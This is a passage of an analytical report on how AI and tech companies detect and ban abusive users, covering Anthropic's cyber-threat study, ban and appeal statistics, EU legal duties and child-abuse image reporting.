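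According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used almost as many techniques as the most skilled, about 16 on average compared with about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. A state-sponsored espionage campaign with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

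Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a mature, well-funded operation. That is plausible, since a model can now supply the knowledge each technique requires. But their study has no matching sample from before these models existed, so it can't measure the change.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents by the US telecoms company, used an earlier version of the data with 793 accounts. Verizon counted how many known hacking tools and malicious programs used each technique. The median observation involved a technique found in 55 of them. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique found in one or none, so these users were mostly getting help with familiar methods. However, detectors designed around familiar methods would find such users most easily, so the sample may understate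 how often people try something unusual.

### What Anthropic changed

Based on these results, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and its probes (detectors that read a model's internal signals) to catch the techniques associated with high risk scores. It is also developing ways to recognise attacks that an AI agent runs largely by itself, for instance when the model carries out many steps without human input or chooses where in a network to go next.

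Guru and colleagues also list safeguards that act on individual requests. On its most capable models, Anthropic now automatically blocks activity such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. It sends riskier tasks that both attackers and defenders perform through a verification programme for security professionals.

Anthropic can make these changes without judging any one person, just as it can when correcting the classifier errors that Clio revealed. If it is wrong about what to look for, the immediate effect is some wasted reviews and some blocked requests from legitimate users.

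But the classifiers also help decide whom Anthropic investigates, so errors in the sample can eventually affect individuals. The study treats every ban as correct and doesn't report how many of the 832 users appealed or succeeded on appeal. If Anthropic had mistakenly banned some professionals who test clients' security, their methods would appear in the data as hackers' methods, and the classifiers would become better at flagging other professionals who work the same way.

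### Whether hackers became more dangerous

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, which is too large an increase to be explained by chance. If the two halves of the sample were about the same size, the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 percentage points, and the increase is more than six times that.

The increase mostly concerns the line between low and medium risk, and even a modest change in scores can move many accounts across a single line. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of accounts in the earlier version of the data were rated high or critical. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, an average increase of about 6 points out of 100 would produce the whole rise.

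Better detection of the riskier accounts could also produce this increase. Suppose 1,000 hackers use Claude in each half of the year, and 330 of them are medium risk or higher each time. In the first half, the study includes 20% of each group, which gives 66 riskier accounts and 134 others, so the riskier share is 33%. In the second half, Anthropic gets better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts, and the study includes 52% of them but still 20% of the others. That gives 172 riskier accounts and 134 others, so the riskier share in the study rises to 56%, even though it is still 33% among all the hackers.

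The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of riskier accounts for each lower-risk one:

observed odds = true odds × (detection rate for riskier accounts / detection rate for the others)

Here the detection rate covers all three filters, from noticing an account to documenting it. The observed odds rose by a factor of about 2.6, from 33 to 67 in the first half to 56 to 44 in the second. The true odds, the ratio of detection rates, or both must have risen. The next table shows what the true share would have been in the second half for different improvements in detection, assuming it was 33% in the first.

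| Improvement in detecting riskier accounts, relative to the others | True share of riskier accounts in the second half |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 1.3 times | 49% |
| 1.6 times | 44% |
| 2 times | 39% |
| 2.6 times | 33% |
| 3 times | 30% |

A 2.6-fold improvement within six months could come from smaller gains at each of the three filters. If riskier accounts became 37% more likely than before, relative to the others, to pass each filter, the combined effect would be about 2.6. The ratio could also rise without Anthropic catching more hackers overall. Its investigators have limited time, and if they spent more of it on serious cases and less on routine ones, they would catch more of the riskier accounts and fewer of the others.

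Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but don't estimate by how much. As evidence of a real change, they cite what users asked for. Requests involving account discovery, which means finding out what accounts exist on a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, and those involving automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Requests involving tool development fell by 12%, and those involving phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes could reflect a shift towards working inside networks. They could also result from better detection, because if Anthropic caught a larger share of the riskier users, the techniques those users prefer would become more common in the sample. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, but this doesn't help decide between the two explanations because the number of techniques has so little to do with risk.

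The scores could also have risen without any change in the users or in who got caught. Verizon says that Anthropic's risk rating depends partly on how many times its detectors flagged an account, so a more sensitive detector could raise the rating of someone who behaved as before. The score also depends on how well the model could help with the requested harm, so the same request could have earned more points as Claude improved during the year. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from the model. Guru and colleagues don't say whether they scored both halves with the same version of the classifiers.

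The study also concludes that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. The published figures can't establish this because they are shares of a sample and the study doesn't report how many accounts fell in each half. Even a rising count of bans could reflect better detection or more people using Claude.

My reading of these figures would be too generous to either side if it picked one explanation, since both probably played a part.

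### What would separate the explanations

Random audits would give the most direct answer, because investigators would choose accounts regardless of whether they had been flagged. A sample of about 70 hackers from each half of the year would usually be enough to tell a true share of 33% from one of 56%. But if 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a hacker, finding 70 would mean examining about 700,000 accounts, nearly all of them innocent. Anthropic could reduce that number with weighted sampling like Pinterest's.

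Anthropic could also keep an old detector running unchanged beside the new one and calculate the trend only from accounts the old one flags, so that improvements to the new detector don't affect the result. It would also have to keep its rules for scoring and documenting accounts the same. But hackers may learn to avoid the old detector, and the skilled ones would probably learn first, which would hide a real increase in risk.

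Leads from other companies offer an easier way to check detection. Suppose partners report 50 riskier accounts and 50 others in each half. If Anthropic had already caught 10 of each group in the first half, but 26 of the riskier accounts and 10 of the others in the second, its detection rate for riskier accounts would have risen 2.6-fold relative to its rate for the others. This works only if the partners find hackers independently of Anthropic and their method doesn't change.

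A better classifier at Anthropic can't increase the number of breaches that victims report, so data on actual break-ins is a useful check. Verizon compared the two kinds of data for phishing. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for gaining access to a system that the banned users sought help with, but the share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with phishing has barely moved in the past few years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations it covers. The total number of successful attacks could still have grown, and Verizon doesn't count fraud against individuals.

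Verizon's current data can't settle the question about risk, because it ends in October 2025, early in the second half of Anthropic's study. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue also points out that an attack enters the data only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, and one of Verizon's contributors received a report of it. And investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

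Repeating Anthropic's study next year would not be enough to show whether hackers had changed. Anthropic now focuses its detectors more on the techniques that were associated with high risk scores, so a new sample would probably contain more high-risk accounts even if hackers were behaving the same way.

### Why the group's profile is weak evidence against one account

Security professionals use many of the same techniques as the banned users. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a realistic test copies what a criminal would do. Anthropic's description of the safeguards on its Fable 5 model lists lateral movement, exploit development and gaining higher privileges on a system as part of these professionals' daily work. Anthropic says a legitimate case differs from a harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

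The study can't supply a likelihood ratio for any technique, because it has no innocent users to compare with the banned ones.

Asking about lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk among the banned users, but it could be a poor way to find hackers among all users. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to hackers and 100,000 to penetration testers. If 6.5% of the hackers ask about lateral movement, as in the study, that makes 650 accounts. If 10% of the penetration testers also ask, that adds 10,000. Even if nobody else asked, only about 6% of the accounts asking would belong to hackers.

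The number of techniques someone uses wouldn't distinguish a tester from a criminal any better. A tester who examines a whole network may need as many as a criminal does, and the difference between 16 and 20 techniques is weak evidence even of a hacker's skill. The risk score has a similar weakness when applied to one person, since a tester can earn points for technical skill, for using a coding agent and for setting off the classifiers. The tester would earn none for malicious intent, but the score is a sum, so the total wouldn't be zero.

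Anthropic needs evidence about the target before it acts against one of these accounts. Written permission from the network's owner would support the tester's explanation of the work, while passwords stolen from an organisation that never agreed to a test would contradict it. Because anyone can claim to have permission, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* checks applicants' identities and asks them to describe their security work in advance. Individuals can apply only for its Defense Access tier, not for Red Team Access, which is reserved for organisations. A freelance tester may therefore have no way to give Anthropic this context before a classifier flags the work.

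## Bans and appeals: what the figures show and what users are owed

If Anthropic bans a penetration tester by mistake, the tester can explain the work in an appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those two numbers are compatible with an error rate anywhere from about four in every thousand bans to nearly one in ten. How much a mistake matters also depends on what the user lost and how quickly they could get it back.

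### Anthropic's half-yearly figures

Anthropic publishes its counts of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. Anthropic (2025) has the oldest counts, for July to December 2024, and Anthropic (2026) has the newest. The last two columns show the number of overturned bans divided by the number of appeals and by the number of bans.

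| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

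In the last period, bans rose almost eightfold, appeals rose by nearly as much, and overturns rose about 25-fold. If the same kinds of bans as in late 2025 again led to 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturns, then 11.6% of the other 346,000 appeals succeeded. Chance can't explain such a change, but a single faulty detector could, if it banned a large batch of innocent users whose accounts Anthropic then restored. Reviewers may also have become more careful or more lenient. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise and doesn't break the totals down by type of violation.

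The bans may not be comparable across the whole series. In August 2025, the only grounds for action Anthropic named were violations of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, it also listed its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The totals may have begun to include people whose only violation was connecting from an unsupported country, or Anthropic may have described an existing practice more fully. The wording changed one period before the overturns jumped, so the change doesn't explain the jump.

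When complaint or overturn rates change significantly at the social network X, its engineers re-examine the automated system behind the decisions. An overturn rate, like a flag rate, is useful for spotting changes, provided that the same kinds of users keep appealing and staff keep reviewing appeals in the same way.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The error rate is the share of banned accounts that had not broken the rule for which the company banned them. Call it e. The number of overturns also depends on a, the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and on s, the share of their appeals that succeed. If the company overturns only mistaken bans, then

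overturned bans / all bans = e × a × s

The error rate is 0.37% only if every wrongly banned user appeals and wins. If some don't appeal, or appeal and lose, more bans were mistaken than the 42,000 that were overturned.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Mistaken bans, January to June 2026 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.92% |
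| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 1,050,000 | 9.2% |

The published figures are consistent with every row of the table. Overall, Anthropic received one appeal for every 29 bans. Innocent users presumably appeal more often than spammers, but many innocent people may not bother, especially if they had a free account and can switch to another chatbot.

Appeals are probably not a random sample of bans, and reviewers probably make mistakes, so the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded is an unreliable estimate of the error rate, the share of bans that were mistaken. Innocent users have more reason to appeal, which pushes the success rate above the error rate. Reviewers who miss mistaken bans push it down, as do failed automated appeals that spammers file for thousands of accounts.

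Reviewers are likely to repeat the original mistake if they see only the original evidence. For example, a reviewer who reads only the flagged passages of a novelist's chats about poisoning sees the same suspicious text that triggered the classifier.

The rate among ordinary users could also be much higher than the average for all bans. If automated networks held 90% of the 11.4 million accounts and Anthropic was right to ban all of those, the 42,000 overturns would fall among the remaining 1.14 million accounts, a ratio of 3.7%, or ten times the published average. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the accounts were automated or came from countries where it offers no service. Banning a user in such a country would be correct under Anthropic's rules even if the user had done nothing harmful, so an error rate would not count that ban.

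Companies sometimes reverse decisions that were correct. In February 2026, Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools with Antigravity, its AI coding app, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). It kept the rule against such tools and named three forbidden programs. Many of those users had presumably broken the rule and were forgiven, so counting every reversal as an error would overstate how often Google was wrong.

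Social media companies reverse far more of their decisions than Anthropic does. EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The blogging company Automattic approved 42% of users' appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates, according to its *Appeals by Reporters*. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

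One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of its early decisions. But Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that this total includes cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the disputed content. These figures also mix decisions about single posts with decisions about whole accounts, so they are a poor benchmark for Anthropic. They do suggest that the success rate depends heavily on who decides and how missing evidence is handled.

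### What a random re-review would add

Anthropic could measure its error rate by selecting bans at random, whether or not the user had appealed, and giving them to reviewers who had no part in the original decision. If they found mistakes in 5% of 2,000 bans, the true error rate would probably be between 4% and 6%. At half an hour per case, the review would take 1,000 hours. Measuring a trend would take far longer because it requires a more precise estimate, but one point either way is accurate enough to tell a good system from a bad one.

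The company would have to sample each type of ban separately, or bulk-registered spam accounts would far outnumber the cases about individual users in the sample. The reviewers checking the sample should not know the classifier's score or the first reviewer's conclusion. They should also have evidence that the first reviewer lacked, such as the whole conversation if the first reviewer saw only an excerpt.

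To measure how often these reviewers miss mistaken bans, Anthropic could mix in bans it had already overturned as mistakes. If the reviewers upheld a third of those, they would probably be missing at least a third of the other mistakes, since the known ones are likely to be the easiest to recognise. If they found that 5% of the other bans were mistaken, the true rate would then be 7.5% or more.

Unsuccessful appeals should be sampled separately to check for wrongly banned users. In the first half of 2026, up to 356,000 appeals failed or were still pending. If 5% of them came from innocent users, up to 17,800 people had asked Anthropic to correct a mistake and had not got their accounts back.

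Some cases would stay unresolved, because a penetration tester may have had a client's permission that reviewers can't see. Anthropic could report those cases separately, since counting them as correct bans would make the bans look more reliable than the evidence shows.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives half-yearly totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but no overall count of bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes EU moderation data separately, but its counting rules make the figures hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the category for suspensions of service includes warnings, so some users counted there may never have lost access. OpenAI also counts each measure separately when it takes several over one piece of content.

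In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI describes how it bans users. An automated system tracks each account's violations and warns the user that the account is at risk. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may block the user from one service or terminate the whole account. Staff have typically reviewed the individual violations that can lead to termination, and a person decides any appeal. The warnings also help innocent users. For example, a novelist who keeps setting off the same classifier can object before losing the account.

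That report has a section on accuracy and possible error rates, but it does not give the share of bans that were mistaken. It cites a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test. This figure only compares the model with its predecessor.

Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the services that EU law classes as very large platforms and search engines, so its totals reflect a different mix of services and decisions than Anthropic's ban figures do.

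### Google's mistaken suspension of a whole account

On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), he said Antigravity had refused to let him use its models until he completed an identity check, and Google had banned the account while he was trying to do so. Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that subscribing to Gemini, Google's AI model, could cause them to lose their entire account.

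The timing had misled them. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) quotes Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, who blamed "automated account security signals, not Antigravity usage". Noah later wrote that the account had been inactive for some time and that activating a gift linked to a trial had apparently triggered the fraud detection. A thief who took over a forgotten account might do the same. But a free offer also gives many honest people a reason to return to old accounts, which makes the pattern more common and weaker as evidence of theft.

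Someone whose Google account is disabled loses access to Gmail, Photos and Drive, and to other websites where they sign in with Google. They also can't receive password resets sent to their Gmail address for accounts elsewhere. Noah had less at stake than most, because this was a secondary account and Google restored it within a day. His case is weak evidence of how fast ordinary appeals go, because a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised a fix. As Sharma points out, most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

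Another developer, Ed Andersen, said Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays creators. Andersen didn't report losing his whole Google account. He argued that Google should block individual services when something goes wrong.

On 30 November, Google called Noah's suspension a mistake and compared its security systems to a bank's fraud checks. It described false positives as rare but gave no rate. It also said that when someone breaks the rules of Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service.

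*Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google then changed Antigravity's terms. The old terms allowed Google to suspend a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" (Gemini CLI is a command-line tool for programmers), and developers feared that the consequences might go further. Under the new clause, Google limits the suspension to Antigravity, offers an appeal, and promises "no impact on your broader Google account". The clause doesn't commit Google to giving the warning, which remains its stated practice.

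None of this would have helped Noah, whose account Google locked for security reasons. For cases like his, Google is expanding verification by text message, which Pichai said would let more people resolve such problems in seconds. Owners who have changed their phone number since they last used the account may still have to wait for a review.

### How sure a company is and how much it takes away

A company's confidence that a user broke the rules doesn't settle how severe its response should be. Write p for the probability that the user is an offender, H for the harm that a measure prevents if so, and L for the harm it does to an innocent user. The measure does more good than harm on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

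p > L / (L + H)

Suppose that blocking an offender from a coding tool prevents 4 units of harm, and blocking an innocent developer causes 1 unit. The company should then block a developer if it is more than 20% sure that they are an offender. Locking the developer's whole account would prevent the same 4 units of harm if they are an offender but cause 40 units if they are innocent, so the company should lock it only if it is more than about 91% sure.

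Even a company that is 95% sure should not choose the wider lock in this example, because the lock would do 1.8 units of good on average and the tool ban would do 3.75. The company should therefore compare each measure with narrower ones that would prevent the same harm. Even if Google were almost certain from its login records that someone had used a forbidden program with Antigravity, it would have no reason to take away their email.

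Suspected account theft is different because a thief inside the account can read the owner's mail and reset their passwords, so closing only one service would leave the owner exposed. A broad lock can be reasonable even at fairly low confidence, as long as the real owner can undo it quickly. Text-message verification helps because it lowers L, even if the detector makes as many mistakes as before.

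A mistaken ban can harm one user far more than another. Developers pointed out after Noah's post that someone banned from Claude loses a coding tool, while someone banned from Google can lose much of their digital life. But a small business that has built its product on Claude might suffer more from losing it than from losing a spare Google account. A provider usually knows which of its services a customer relies on, and could require stronger evidence before it cuts off the heaviest users.

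### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service restricts a user because their information is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give them "a clear and specific statement of reasons". Such restrictions include suspending or terminating an account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

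Online platforms, the hosting services that also distribute users' information to the public, have further duties. Article 20 requires them to let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and software alone may not decide the complaint. Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists suspended accounts among the disputes the centre accepts, but the six services the centre covers are all social media, such as Facebook and TikTok, so someone banned from a chatbot would need to find another body.

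Article 23 deals with repeat offenders. Platforms must suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period, according to the text on Prighter. Before they do, they have to consider

- how many illegal items the user provided
- what proportion of the user's items these were
- how serious the misuse was and what consequences it had
- what the user intended, where the platform can tell.

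Twelve illegal items count more heavily against a user whose account contains only those twelve than against one whose account contains 3,000 items. The proportion of illegal items and the user's intention help the platform judge what kind of user it is dealing with, while the seriousness of the violation matters more in deciding how much access to remove.

Article 23 covers only manifestly illegal content. According to the Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. Article 14 requires platforms to make those decisions diligently, objectively and proportionately, but it doesn't prescribe a warning or the four factors. Articles 17 and 20 apply when the problem is information that the user provided, so they may not cover bans for reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, or a security lock like the one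 on Noah's account.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, may fill part of this gap. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must still let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

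Companies and users can disagree about whether a ban meets either condition. A company might argue that its decisions aren't solely automated because an employee approves them. But in the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, the rule might still cover bans if an employee approved every one that a classifier recommended. Losing a mailbox or a source of income might be significant enough to meet the other condition, but losing a free chatbot for a weekend probably isn't.

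### Which parts of a chatbot the rules cover

A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into the Digital Services Act's categories. When a user publishes a custom version of ChatGPT in OpenAI's public catalogue, OpenAI distributes that user's information much as a platform would. In a private chat, OpenAI stores the user's prompts and files, which looks like hosting, but the model writes the answers, so lawyers can dispute whether the chat as a whole is a hosting service. In April 2026 the European Commission said that large language models could fall within the Act but that it had to assess them case by case (Williams and Meijer, 2026, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*).

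The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT is a very large online search engine, a category for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page lists 185.6 million users for ChatGPT's search features alone. By January 2027, OpenAI has to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public security, minors and users' well-being.

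It is still unclear how far this reaches into ordinary chats. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because the chat doesn't necessarily search the web. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Even if the Commission agrees, banned users would not automatically gain a right to be told the reasons for a ban or to use a complaint system. The DSA places those duties on hosting services and online platforms, and designation as a search engine doesn't make a service either of these.

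OpenAI's EU report for 2025 covers the chat interface, search, custom versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's developer forum and the video generator Sora. According to the report, users can challenge certain moderation decisions through the company's internal complaint system.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower and covers only the aspects of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers within the Act's scope. Anthropic says on a help page that its EU user numbers up to October 2025 were well below 45 million. That exempts it from the extra duties of the largest services, but the duty to give reasons applies to hosting services of any size. If private chats are outside the Act's scope, a user banned over one would have to rely mainly on data-protection law.

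### Whether explanations help offenders

AI companies have an understandable motive for keeping explanations short because offenders could learn from them how to avoid detection. Someone who discovered that a shared payment card had exposed a network of accounts would use separate cards next time. Anthropic keeps the number of Clio's clusters secret for a similar reason.

The Digital Services Act limits how much companies must explain. Their reasons need only be as specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and they don't owe reasons to people who spread deceptive commercial content in bulk. A company can also tell a user what they are accused of without describing how it detected them. For example, if it says it closed the account over requests for ransomware on two particular dates, the user knows what to respond to without learning anything about the classifier's cut-off.

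Professional offenders can learn a good deal about what leads to a ban without any explanation. An operator with 1,000 accounts can try different behaviour on each and see which ones get banned. An innocent user with one account can't experiment, so vague reasons for a ban do the most harm to the people appeals are supposed to protect.

In *Appeal Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber describes losing access to Antigravity in June 2026. The error message mentioned only a violation of the terms of service. The user guessed that Google suspected them of using forbidden third-party tools, and denied ever using any. Nobody outside Google can check that denial, and the real accusation may have been something else.

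A bare denial is weak evidence of innocence because guilty users can write one as easily as innocent users can, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A supporting document, such as the manuscript of a crime novel, would be much more informative. But users can send the right document only if they know which conversation led to the ban. If they don't, reviewers will reject more appeals from innocent people, and the lower overturn rate will make the bans look more accurate than they are.

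The argument for secrecy is strongest when the evidence consists of links between accounts, such as payment records and timing. A 2025 Court of Justice ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggests a compromise. If a company wants to protect trade secrets when explaining an automated decision, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An AI company could let an independent reviewer see its evidence about a network and tell the user only that it believes the account belongs to a network. Someone who had unknowingly bought access from a dishonest reseller could then send proof of identity and payment without learning which link had exposed the network.

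## Child-abuse images: known matches, classifier guesses and mandatory reports

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to do about users who break their rules, but United States law requires online providers to report sexual images of children. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that makes them available to the police. A mistaken report can therefore start a criminal investigation, and the company cannot undo that by restoring the user's account.

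The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires a provider to report an apparent violation "as soon as reasonably possible" after it has "actual knowledge" of it. If the facts only suggest that someone is planning such a crime, reporting is optional. The duty doesn't cover other kinds of planned violence, and the law doesn't require anyone to scan for the images. Companies that do scan, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use two methods that produce very different evidence.

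### A match and an estimate

Hash matching compares a file with a list of images that people have confirmed as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Software reduces each image to a short code called a hash. An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so providers also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes, crops or re-saves the picture. The provider chooses how close two perceptual hashes must be to count as a match. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

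A correct match identifies a file as a copy of a particular image, which analysts had already judged to show abuse without knowing who would later upload it. A classifier estimates how likely it is that an image analysts haven't reviewed shows abuse. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, mentions a Google classifier that uses this estimate to prioritize images for human review. Providers need classifiers because a hash list can't find abuse that nobody has catalogued, and a new image may show a child who is still in danger. Neither method establishes who uploaded the file, since someone may have stolen the account.

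### A million false matches at Amazon

Hash matching loses its advantage if the provider accepts loose matches. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its AI models on them, and automatically reported 1,098,047 to NCMEC. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had since found 99.6% of the reports to be false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said that Amazon had used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

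If Amazon scanned two billion items, about 1 harmless item in 1,800 produced a false match. That is about one-eighteenth of the classifier's 1% false positive rate in the first worked example, but the precision was only 0.4%, less than half that of the classifier. Real abuse images were so rare, at about 1 in 460,000 items, that false matches still far outnumbered them.

These Amazon reports accused nobody, because the images came from websites rather than customers' accounts, but they did mislead the public. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the CyberTipline form has a single box for "Generative AI", which Amazon had ticked. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The press described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, but none of Amazon's reports concerned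 an AI-generated image. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

Amazon handles customers' photographs more carefully on Amazon Photos, where human reviewers verify hash matches. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts on that service.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. Hash matches produced 12,614 of them (84%) and the classifier for new material produced 2,018 (13%). Another 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. The three categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

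For the same six months, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports containing 126,226 pieces of content, without dividing them by method. That is more than eight times Anthropic's total, but the ratio doesn't establish how much more abuse ChatGPT attracts. OpenAI may have more users who upload images, and according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, it reports users' requests for such material as well as uploads.

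Neither company publishes how many users it reported, how many files it scanned, or how many of its reports NCMEC or the police confirmed. Without a confirmation rate, outsiders can't calculate the precision of either company's reports. Hash matches make up a large share of Anthropic's total, which is encouraging, but Amazon's million mistakes came from hash matching too, so readers would also need to know how close a match had to be and whether a person looked at the image.

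Even the growth in reports is hard to interpret. OpenAI told a US senator in a letter that it had made 947 reports containing 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024. Two years later, it made 134 times as many reports, but they contained only 39 times as many pieces, because the average report had shrunk from 3.4 pieces to about one. Much of the apparent increase therefore reflects how OpenAI divides content into reports. OpenAI's own *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends bundling files by user or incident instead of sending one report per file.

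### The father Google reported in 2021

The best-known mistake in this field came from a classifier. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom the press called Mark, photographed his toddler's genitals because a doctor needed to see them. Google's classifier flagged the pictures, and Google disabled his account and reported him. The police obtained search warrants for everything in the account, including his messages, internet searches and location data, according to Gizmodo. They concluded that no crime had occurred. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, as well as his phone plan, which was also with Google.

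A hash list would not have caught these photographs, since they were new. The classifier arguably worked as intended when it sent them for review, because it should flag images of naked children. The human check failed. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* quotes Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, who reported that moderators judged the images to violate Google's rules, both in Mark's case and in a similar one involving a father in Houston. A medical photograph and an abusive one can look alike, so a moderator who sees only the picture adds little to the classifier's estimate. Looking at more photographs didn't help either. EFF, a digital rights group, says that Google's employees went through Mark's whole collection of family photographs.

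Google also rejected Mark's appeal, which is harder to excuse. He sent the company the police report that cleared him, new evidence from investigators who had seen far more than the moderators, and Google still refused to restore his account. Hill later said that neither father got his account back, though one recovered some of the data that Google had given to the police.

Google now says that people review all newly identified material before it acts, and that it is updating its approach to take account of context. Mark's case also involved human review, so the changes to what happens afterwards are more relevant. Google may examine the surrounding content and then choose between issuing a warning, restricting some services and disabling the account. A user can appeal twice and add information the second time. These changes do not guarantee that a police clearance would settle the matter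 today, but a reviewer who asks why a parent took a picture is more likely to notice that it was for a doctor.

Even if such errors are rare, they could affect many people. In 2021 Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child-abuse material, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If 1 in 1,000 of those decisions was wrong, more than 270 people lost their accounts by mistake.

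### Apple's threshold of 30

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would have made it much harder to accuse someone over a few pictures, but later withdrew the plan after criticism from privacy advocates. According to a security review by Apple (2021), as an iPhone uploaded photographs to Apple's cloud, it would have compared each one with an encrypted list of known abuse images and attached a sealed "safety voucher" containing the result and a low-resolution copy. Neither the phone nor Apple could have told whether a single photograph had matched. Apple's servers could have opened the matching vouchers only once an account had about 30 matches, and dummy vouchers would have stopped Apple from counting matches below that number.

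Once the vouchers were open, Apple would have checked the pictures with a second, independent hash, and then a person would have looked at them. Apple would have closed the account and reported it only after that review.

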